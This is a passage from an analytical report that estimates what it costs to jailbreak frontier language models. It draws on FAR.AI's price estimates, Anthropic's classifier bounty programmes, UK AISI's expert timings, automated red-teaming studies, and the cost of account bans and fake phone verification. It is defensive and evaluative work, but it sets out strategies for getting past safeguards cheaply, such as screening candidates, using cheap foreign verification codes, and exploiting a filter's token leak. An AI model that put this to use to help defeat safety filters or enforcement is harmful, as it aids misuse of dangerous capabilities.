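Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea expose a single weakness, while ten different ideas expose ten. The model with ten weaknesses is more worrying because its developer has more to repair, but an attacker who picks candidates at random can expect to find a working one equally soon in either case. With ten successes among 1,000 candidates, he will try about ninety on average. The formula assumes such an attacker, so its duplication factor makes the price too high.

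Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates contains 20 that always work and 980 that work 20 per cent of the time. Each attempt costs ten cents, and the duplication factor is 2.

| | Attacker who screens | Attacker who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Attempts per candidate | 15.1 | 103 |
| Candidates tried | 50 | 50 |
| Duplication factor | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost | $151 | $1,030 |

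### The prices FAR.AI found

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting a candidate once if it was universal in at least one domain. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on each model by the number of jailbreaks found, which gave averages of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They therefore spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The Gemini average is imprecise because it is based on only 18 successes. A 95 per cent interval for the number of successes runs from about 11 to 28, which puts the average between about $180 and $440.

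Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend who stops at the first jailbreak, with and without a screen.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, screens | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, does not screen | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screens | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
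| Gemini 3.1 Pro, does not screen | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either attacker | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Almost all of these prices are higher than the averages of $58 and $278, for several reasons. Someone who needs only one jailbreak cannot spread the total cost over 63 jailbreaks. Under the formula, the attacker confirms each promising candidate with 103 attempts, whereas the testers ran at most 72 requests per domain in the last stage of their funnel. The duplication factor also raises the price. Finally, the averages pool the five domains, while the table gives a price for each.

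The methods differ most on the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the testers broke Grok, at $206 with a screen and $954 without. All three prices come from the same experiment, and the highest is about forty times the lowest. The ranking of the domains may differ because many of the cyber jailbreaks resembled each other, but Timm and colleagues don't break the prices down far enough to tell. They say the choice of method never changed the order of the models.

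The stop-at-first figures are closer to the actual cost for an attacker who wants a single jailbreak. The averages suit an attacker who needs a supply of jailbreaks, such as a criminal seller who has to replace each one when the developer blocks it.

FAR.AI's publicity overstated its results. The launch post states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but the testers found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the random and expert-chosen successes to report 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok and 249 on Gemini. The combinations are distinct, but many may share one idea, which is why Timm and colleagues included the duplication factor.

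### What the expert added

Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 (77 per cent) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46 per cent) were on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3 per cent and 1.8 per cent of the random candidates. To find a universal jailbreak, a random searcher would expect to try about 16 candidates on Grok and 56 on Gemini, while someone using the red-teamer's list would expect to try one or two on Grok and just over two on Gemini. The red-teamer's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

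Timm and colleagues found that the expert and the random search tended to do best on the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The expert had not tailored the list to any model, so an expert who did might also break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood all 1,500 candidates.

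The expert's time might not pay for itself on a model as weak as Grok 4.5, since an hour of skilled work can cost more than $58. Expertise probably contributes more through the software, which random search also depends on. Timm and colleagues warn that, for attackers without their tools, the figures are a guide to how hard different models are to break relative to each other, not absolute prices.

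### How much does "more than $14,200" tell us?

When no candidate passes, the formula divides by zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues get a finite number by using the rule of three: if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 in *n*. For a pool of 1,500 candidates that is 1 in 500, so the attacker would have to try at least 500 on average. If all 1,500 had been chosen at random, this limit would still allow as many as 200,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

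The $14,200 bound applies to the average attacker's cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. Timm and colleagues overstate it when they say they are 95 per cent confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker will have to spend at least that much to find it. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 500 chance of working and the expected cost is exactly $14,200. An amateur with RAND's $1,000 would then succeed about 7 per cent of the time, and a lone professional with $10,000 about half the time. If twenty amateurs each spent $1,000 on separate random searches, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeded, and that person might then post the result. The true odds could be much lower, or zero, but the test doesn't rule out odds this high.

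A more serious problem is that the same $14,200 appears for all four models and both kinds of attacker, although by the printed formula the bound should depend on the model's price per attempt and on how many attempts the attacker makes on each candidate. The figure is unchanged in the revised version of the paper, dated 5 August 2026. When Timm and colleagues varied the screen from zero to thirty requests, the bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. Over the same range, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median price across the five domains fell from $3,300 to $285, then rose to $979.

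The bound barely moves, which suggests that the calculation counts the full 103 attempts for nearly every candidate, as if the screen saved no attempts. At that rate, 500 candidates would take about 51,500 attempts, and the $14,200 implies a price of about 27.5 cents per attempt. Attempts on Grok cost less than that on average, because the random search made at least 40,000 of them for about $3,650 in total, or at most about 9 cents each. By the same reasoning, attempts on Gemini averaged at most about 12.5 cents.

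Only FAR.AI can confirm which calculation it ran, but if the printed formula is right, the bounds for an attacker who screens are much lower. At 9 cents per attempt, with no candidate passing the screen, the bound for biology on Grok 4.5 would be 500 × 8 × $0.09, or about $360. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5 cents per attempt would give about $1,100. Timm and colleagues don't list the cost of an attempt on either model, so the $1,100 could be much too high or much too low.

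The hundredfold gap that FAR.AI announced comes from comparing $58, an average over many jailbreaks, with a lower bound for a single one. On equal terms, an attacker who screens would pay $102 for a universal chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and, if the correction above is right, at least $1,100 on Claude Fable 5. That gap is more than tenfold and could be far larger, because nobody found any jailbreak on Claude. The order of the models doesn't depend on the correction. It also has some outside support from the August 2026 rankings in security company F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), which put Claude Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

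The correction matters more when the bound is compared with an attacker's budget. A bound of $14,200 is above the lone professional's $10,000 budget, while a bound of $1,100 is only slightly above the amateur's $1,000.

### What the search left out

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which adjust each new attempt according to how the model answered the last one. They say such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI had deliberately not set the hardest possible test. A serious attacker would be most likely to use adaptive attacks against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the bound doesn't apply to the attackers who matter most for those models. An adaptive attack could cost less than random search if it succeeds quickly, but it could also cost more.

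The prices also go out of date quickly. Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3 within weeks of FAR.AI's first round of tests in late June. The expert's candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. All four models in the main comparison now have successors. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which suggests that the number of attempts matters for the newer models too. The article gives success rates but no dollar costs.

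### Counting computation instead of dollars

A dollar price changes whenever a developer changes its fees. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. They estimate that a model needs about 2 × *N* × *L* operations to process a text, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the length in tokens. They add up the operations of the target model, any other model that helps the attacker, and the judge. They then plot the success rate against this total to get a "risk-compute curve", and use it to find the average computation used per request by the time half the requests have succeeded. They also calculate average efficiency, the success gained per trillion operations.

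Researchers ran three published automated attacks, one of which needs the model's parameters, on ten open-weight models, with at most ten queries per request. Tulu 3, a research model, has public copies from several stages of its training. After its developers trained it on example answers, two of the three attacks never reached a 50 per cent success rate. After further training on people's preferences between answers, the same two attacks reached 50 per cent with 521 trillion and 80 trillion operations. After a last stage of training on tasks with checkable answers, they needed 504 trillion and 72 trillion. The third attack needed the fewest operations, and the number fell steadily from 52 trillion after the training on examples to 26 trillion at the end. The final copy a developer releases may therefore be easier to break than an earlier one.

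Safety training also had mixed results. A version of the open-weight model Qwen3 with extra safety training took 43 per cent more computation to break with one attack and 16 per cent more with another. But the attack that uses the model's parameters reached a 50 per cent success rate on this version after 189 trillion operations, and it never reached that rate on the ordinary version. Within a single model, the computation needed varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm.

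Counting operations puts very different attacks on one scale, but the totals are hard to interpret. A larger model needs more operations for every answer, so some of the extra computation needed to break it comes from its size alone. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, which is fourteen times larger, computation rose twentyfold for the attack that needs access to the parameters and 2.8-fold for the attack that used the least computation. On the small version, a 320-token answer takes about a third of a trillion operations, so even ten answers take little more than 3 trillion. The reported total for the attack that used the least computation was 8.2 trillion, so most of it must have come from the judge, whose work an attacker could do by reading the answers himself.

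The most demanding attack took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor to work through 200 requests. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is 3 to 10 cents per request. The computing power for these attacks would cost any attacker very little, so the method is better for comparing safeguards than for judging who can afford to break them. Someone attacking a model on the developer's own computers pays the developer's fees, whatever the underlying computation costs.

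### Counting attempts until the first success

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar et al., 2026) applies survival analysis to jailbreaks. This method can account for attacks that end before the model is jailbroken, just as it accounts for patients still alive at the end of a medical trial, who are known only to have survived at least that long. The paper measures an attacker's effort by the number of strategies tried, and a model "survives" each strategy that fails.

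The calculation starts from the first strategy to succeed on each harmful task, if any did within the budget. The discovery function Dis(*s*) is the share of tasks on which at least one of the first *s* strategies has worked. The Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery summarises this curve in one number, the sum of Dis(1), Dis(2) and so on to the end of the budget. A higher value means that attackers break the model after fewer strategies or on more tasks.

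Suppose ten strategies together break 60 per cent of tasks on each of two models. On model A, the first strategy breaks all of those tasks. On model B, each strategy adds 6 percentage points. The success rates are the same, but model A scores 6.0 and model B scores 3.3. An attacker who stops at the first success, or after ten failures, runs an average of 4.6 strategies per task on model A and 7.3 on model B. If each strategy costs a dollar, the attacker pays about $7.70 per broken task on model A and $12.20 on model B.

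Talokar and colleagues also estimate how the attacker's language affects the chance that the next strategy works on a task that has resisted so far. They compare each task only with itself in other languages, so that differences in task difficulty don't look like effects of language. Attacks in languages with less text online were not consistently more successful, although researchers had often found that they were against ordinary chatbots.

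The targets were AI agents, models that can use software tools to carry out a task. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten messages per strategy, on 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways. On the open-weight model Qwen3-Next, the agent's average score for completing the tasks was 35.1 out of 100 when it got a single harmful instruction. The average rose to 67.8 with up to five strategies and 72.7 with up to ten, so doubling the limit on strategies added less than five points.

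A discovery curve would show how likely an attacker is to succeed after spending a given amount, which FAR.AI's $14,200 figure does not. Under FAR.AI's formula, every new candidate is equally likely to work. That is reasonable for random picks from a large pool, but not for an attacker who learns from failures. Talokar and colleagues can measure whether a new candidate's chance of working rises or falls as the attacker goes on, but only up to the tenth strategy. A model that resists all ten on every task scores zero, even if the eleventh would have broken it.

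## How many hours and how much skill does a jailbreak take?

FAR.AI's prices don't include the labor of devising attacks, building tools and checking answers, which may cost more than the requests when a model is well defended. The best public figures on how long this work takes come from the British government, whose specialists attack leading models, and from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack its safeguards.

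### How long government experts took

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. They needed ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about forty times as long.

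The two times measure different jobs. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness in ten minutes. On the later one, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took seven hours. The fortyfold difference shows mainly that an attacker could no longer rely on publicly known weaknesses, not that developing a new jailbreak had become forty times harder.

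A single timing is also noisy. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to about 280 hours. Two equally hard systems would produce a gap this large, in this direction, about once in 43 comparisons. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because the team's other timings also differ widely and in ways that match where developers have invested.

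Those other timings come from Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The summary of the talk also says that open-weight models were fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

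Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", partly because his team has become better at attacking as developers have become better at defending. A team with 2023-level skills would presumably have needed longer than seven hours on the later system, so the timings probably understate how much its safeguards had improved. The timings also cover only systems released by October 2025, so they provide no direct evidence about Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

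Few attackers have the skill and access of the experts who produced these times. OpenAI describes the UK AISI team that tested its biosecurity safeguards as a mixture of AI red-teaming and biosecurity specialists. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that the team could test other parts separately. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems it timed, so its experts may have had less help on those. An outsider would have none of this help and would also have to avoid being banned. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but does not estimate how long.

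### What thousands of hours of paid attacks found

Anthropic has run a series of tests in which a much larger and more varied group of attackers tried to get past its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters block conversations about subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, a private bounty programme. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, including university professors, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242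 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the filters in that test refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold a service that used them. One report seemed to succeed on every question, because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably excluded that report from a test of the filters, though a real attacker would have kept using the error.

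In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for about a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions on chemical weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Anthropic also counts one universal jailbreak in its later summary of the first generation of filters.

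In the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues retested the first-generation design and then tested three new ones, offering bounty hunters a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. They count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Their table labels an attack "universal" only if it did so on all eight.

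| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Finder's own time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours (average for the universal ones) |
| Single filter that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (the universal one) |
| Cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the programme | 33 hours (average for all five) |
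| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that it had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query. The evidence that it was more robust than the first generation is fairly good. If the two had been equally vulnerable, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none only about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence that it was more robust than the two intermediate designs is weak, because at their rates testers would have found one or none nearly half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between programmes.

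### The finder's hours and the crowd's hours

The last column of the table makes jailbreaking look much quicker than it was for most participants, because it includes only the time taken by those who succeeded. On the final version, one person found a high-risk vulnerability in 30 hours, while the whole group worked for 1,736 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues don't give total hours for the other designs, but we can estimate them from the final version, whose testers sent about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 queries against the first-generation design took about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 for each of the four universal jailbreaks found. The single universal jailbreak on the next design took the group about 2,000 hours, and the public challenge of 2025 produced one in 3,700 hours. These estimates are crude because testers may have worked faster in some programmes than others,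 but all three totals per jailbreak are at least twenty times the finder's own time wherever Anthropic reports it.

Which figure applies depends on what an attacker knows about his own ability. A specialist who has broken similar systems can expect to spend about as long as the finder's 27 to 100 hours, which is within the time RAND allows a lone professional. Someone with no track record is a random member of the crowd and should expect to spend thousands of hours or give up. Of RAND's attackers, only the criminal groups and states have that much time. The crowd's figure is too high for an organised team, though, because competing bounty hunters repeat one another's failed attempts.

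Adding unskilled hours doesn't reliably make up for missing skill. Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to the third design in the table without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found some, with "substantial effort and automated tools". They don't say how many hours this took. A developer who relied on the bounty programme alone would have overestimated that design's robustness, and the same could be true of the final version, for which 1,736 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak.

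### Converting hours into dollars

The simplest way to convert hours into dollars is to multiply them by a wage. The right wage is what the person could earn elsewhere, and it varies a lot. The table assumes $60 an hour, as in the invented fraudster case, and $200 an hour for a scarce specialist.

| Labour | Hours | At $60 an hour | At $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI expert, earlier system | 0.17 | $10 | $33 |
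| UK AISI expert, later system | 7 | $420 | $1,400 |
| Average finder, first-generation filters | 27 | $1,620 | $5,400 |
| Finder, second design | 100 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Whole crowd, public challenge | 3,700 | $222,000 | $740,000 |

An amateur with RAND's $1,000 could pay for seven hours of labour at $60 an hour, but not for 27. A lone professional with $10,000 could hire a finder for 100 hours at $60 an hour, but not at $200. Either attacker would first have to find someone able and willing to do the work, which is harder than it looks from the table, particularly if he wants help with a weapon.

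Bounties give a second price for the same labour, but it varies widely. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000, of which almost $3,000 went to people who answered surveys about their hours. The remaining $92,000 or so works out at about $19.50 per hour of attacking, or between $12 and $28 given the uncertainty in the hours. The public challenge paid about $15 an hour. Both figures average over everyone who tried, whereas a winner who earned a $25,000 reward for 100 hours of work would have made $250 an hour.

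At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, a professional who expects to need 1,500 hours per success would give up $90,000 of paid work for a reward of at most $35,000. Taking part makes financial sense only if he has reason to think he is much better than average. Participants are therefore disproportionately people who are very good, overconfident, or happy to work for the experience and fun. They do spend the hours, but the money they accept is weak evidence of what an attacker would have to pay to hire them.

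Bounty hunters also work under easier conditions than real attackers. Anthropic gave them free access to the model, explained how the safeguards were built and, in the later programmes, supplied practice questions with the marking scheme. In the first test, most participants could resubmit after learning which answers had passed. Real attackers have to pay for access, can lose their accounts, and have no one grading their answers. Bounty results therefore underestimate the effort and money they need.

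Other differences shift the estimate in the opposite direction. A programme may never hear from the attackers who need the least effort, because they would rather use a jailbreak than report it. It can also reward answers that an attacker wouldn't want. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the way they graded answers, and they believe the scores greatly overstated how useful many of those answers were.

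Schechter's rule says that an unclaimed reward sets a lower bound on the cost of breaking a system. The rule is unreliable partly because people who can break the system may not be seeking the reward. Outside experts broke the third design, for example, though nobody claimed its full $35,000 reward. Their effort may have been worth more than $35,000, in which case the rule held, or they may not have been bounty hunters. We can't tell which from the unclaimed reward.

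### Developing a jailbreak and copying one

The hours above are development costs, which somebody pays once. After that, each use costs only the fees, the time it takes to apply the jailbreak and the work of checking the answer. If *D* is the development cost, *N* the number of uses before the developer blocks the jailbreak, and *R* the cost of each use, then the average cost per use is

*D* ÷ *N* + *R*

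If a criminal seller pays someone $60 an hour for 100 hours, *D* is $6,000. That comes to $30 per customer with 200 customers, or $120 with 50. If the developer blocks the jailbreak every month, the seller pays $6,000 again every month. The seller in *Malla* who took in about $28,000 over two months could have afforded that, although his customers would have had interruptions. More customers lower the cost for each but make the developer more likely to notice and block the jailbreak. A state agency that keeps a jailbreak secret spreads the cost over fewer uses but may be able to use it for longer.

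The parts of the formula that apply therefore depend on the attacker. A lone extremist who finds a working jailbreak online faces only *R*. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models used parts a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching. Hobbyists often spend unpaid evenings on *D* and then publish the result. In Nigeria, the foreign trainers had already learned how to jailbreak models, so Boko Haram's factions mostly needed time to learn from them. If no public jailbreak still works, the extremist has to take on *D* himself, with the least skill of any attacker. Safeguards that defeat known jailbreaks thus add far more work for him than for a specialist, who would be developing something new anyway.

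Attackers who copy a jailbreak may also get worse answers, because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It scored 74.2 per cent normally, 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent under another. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. An expert might notice that the answers had become unreliable, but a novice who relies on the model for that knowledge would not. The damage varies between jailbreaks, and UK AISI says that the universal jailbreaks its experts find give answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Skilled attackers probably spend some of their extra hours finding a jailbreak that leaves the model competent.

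### How far automation replaces skill

If a program can do the work of a skilled attacker, hours and wages matter much less and the price moves towards the cost of computing. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how good such a program needs to be. They ran more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking and 29 target language models, with open-weight models from the same families in both roles. The attacking models, whose own refusals had been removed, used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers. For each pairing, Panfilov and colleagues took the best method and measured the share of 50 harmful requests on which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked.

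More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores on the social-science questions predicted success best, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion and psychological insight help an attacker more than scientific knowledge does. More capable models were also harder to jailbreak, and success rates fell steeply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

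They summarise this with an equation based on the gap between the two scores. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

*G* = ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*))

and the predicted success rate *p* satisfies

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = 1.73 × *G* − 0.79

The logarithms stretch the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so moving from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than moving from 60 to 65. An attacker whose score equals the target's has a gap of zero and a predicted success rate of 31 per cent. The table applies the equation to a human, to whom Panfilov and colleagues assign a score of 89.8 per cent, and to a model that scores 62 per cent, the same score as the strongest attacker in their study.

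| Target's exam score | Human attacker | Model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 89% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% | 9% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 2% |
| 95% | 11% | Under 1% |

On this forecast, human red-teamers lose most of their effectiveness once models become more capable than they are. Two results from UK AISI count against it. Its testers broke every system they tried, even though by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than people with PhDs on its open-ended science questions. And in a public competition to attack AI agents, which UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, the models' general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (an R² of 0.097). UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

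The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of Panfilov's targets were open-weight models with no separate filters, so the study mainly measured how well models refuse by themselves. The competition's human attackers could carry a trick from one request to the next, while Panfilov's automated attackers started again on every request, which Panfilov and colleagues list as a limit of their study. One exception in their results also supports UK AISI's view. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Meta's later Llama models returned to the general trend.

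Automated attackers have also improved since then. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts, and the most successful attacks were searches that adapted to the models' answers. FAR.AI's test included no attacks of that kind.

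Attackers who can't get a leading model to help them can use an open-weight one, whose capability then determines the gap in Panfilov's equation. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Jailbreaking is a different skill, but if the lag is similar, an automated attacker stays fairly close to the newest targets and overtakes any model that remains on sale for a year without better safeguards. A human attacker working alone improves much more slowly.

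So far, automation has reduced the skill needed to run an attack more than the skill needed to design one. Specialists built UK AISI's technique, and at FAR.AI an expert's hand-picked combinations did far better than the software's random ones. Once such a tool exists, though, a much less skilled person could run it, so many attackers could benefit from one expert's months of work.

Checking the answers is harder to automate. When Panfilov and colleagues used different models to grade an attacker's attempts, the share of requests jailbroken within 25 attempts barely changed, but a better grader was more likely to rank a successful attempt first. They counted an attempt as successful if the target complied with a harmful request, whether or not its instructions were correct.

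## What do accounts, bans and identity checks add to the cost?

An automated attacker saves skilled labour by sending far more requests than a person would, and every request a filter flags gives the developer a reason to close the account. Token prices don't include this risk. Timm and colleagues also leave it out of their estimates, because they assume one account can keep sending blocked requests indefinitely.

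According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the institute's automated attack of February 2026 cost only about $330 for 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filters and about $210 for 800,000 queries against OpenAI's, but it ran on accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to bans.

### Adding bans to the price

A simple formula includes the missing cost:

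*total cost* = *queries* × *price per query* + (*flagged queries* ÷ *flags tolerated per account*) × *cost of an account*

"Flags tolerated" means the average number of flagged requests an account survives before the developer closes it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) uses a similar formula for fraudulent votes on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' preferences. There the attacker pays for each account and each vote, plus a one-off cost for preparing the attack. For jailbreaks, the one-off cost is mostly the development labour priced in the previous section.

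Suppose an attack needs 600,000 queries at $0.0005 each. The filters flag half of them, the developer closes an account after 20 flags, and a new account costs $1. The queries cost $300. The 300,000 flagged queries use up 15,000 accounts, which cost $15,000, so the attacker pays $15,300 in total, 51 times the cost of the queries alone. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

| Invented case | Accounts used | Query fees | Account costs | Total |
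|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15,000 | $300 | $15,000 | $15,300 |
| Queries cost ten times as much | 15,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 |
| Filters flag 1% of queries | 300 | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| Developer tolerates 200 flags | 1,500 | $300 | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Developer tolerates one flag | 300,000 | $300 | $300,000 | $300,300 |
| An account costs 10 cents | 15,000 | $300 | $1,500 | $1,800 |
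| An account costs $50 | 15,000 | $300 | $750,000 | $750,300 |

In the original case, each query costs 0.05 cents in fees and 2.5 cents in lost accounts, so raising the fee barely changes the total. Halving the number of flags allowed before a ban has the same effect as doubling the price of an account. The original total exceeds the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to a lone professional, but if accounts cost 10 cents each, that budget would cover the attack five times.

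Bans mainly penalise attackers who use volume in place of skill, and they cost a skilled searcher much less. The person who found a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final filters took 30 hours, or about 3,400 queries at that programme's average pace. On the invented terms, that search would use up $85 worth of accounts (85 of them) and $1,800 of labour at $60 an hour. Accounts also add little to the cost of FAR.AI's random search. Screening 500 candidates with eight requests each takes 4,000 attempts, and even if the developer flagged every one, the accounts would cost $200.

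The formula assumes the developer judges each account alone. A developer that recognises a group of linked accounts can close all of them at once, including those that have not drawn enough flags to be banned individually. If the attacker lost every batch halfway through its allowance, he would need 30,000 accounts instead of 15,000. The formula also ignores time. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists usage quotas, rate limits, money, monitoring and enforcement among the restrictions on an attacker's query budget. An account limited to 100 queries a day would need four days to send 400, so an attacker with few accounts may run out of time before money.

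### What a fake account costs

Most online platforms confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and sellers will receive the code on someone else's behalf for a fee. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of these fees for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025 a code cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The underlying study appeared in *Science* as *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

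15,000 codes would cost $3,900 at the American price and almost $74,000 at the Japanese price. Fraudsters on WhatsApp and Telegram have to buy local numbers because people can see the number behind an account. Nobody sees the number behind a chatbot account, so if the developer accepts numbers from every country, an attacker can buy the cheapest ones.

The codes do not always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's worked more than 90 per cent of the time, largely because some sellers use virtual numbers that platforms can recognise. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. The invented price of $1 falls between them. But the averages cover shops, games and social media, and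 the university gives no separate figure for AI developers.

Accounts with paid access cost more. In December 2025 the security firm eSentire found criminals renting out shares of ChatGPT Plus accounts from $6.99 a month. At that price, access to 15,000 accounts would cost about $105,000 a month, if anyone had that many for sale. The seller claimed to have sold 168. Alexander Feick of eSentire said buyers expect to lose these shared accounts every few weeks. He was describing buyers who use them for phishing and similar crimes, which may draw fewer flags than searching for a jailbreak.

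Bulk buyers can pay less than the list prices suggest, because several accounts can share one phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much this saves. If a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account also has a cost *c* of its own, the cost per account is

*K* ÷ *m* + *c*

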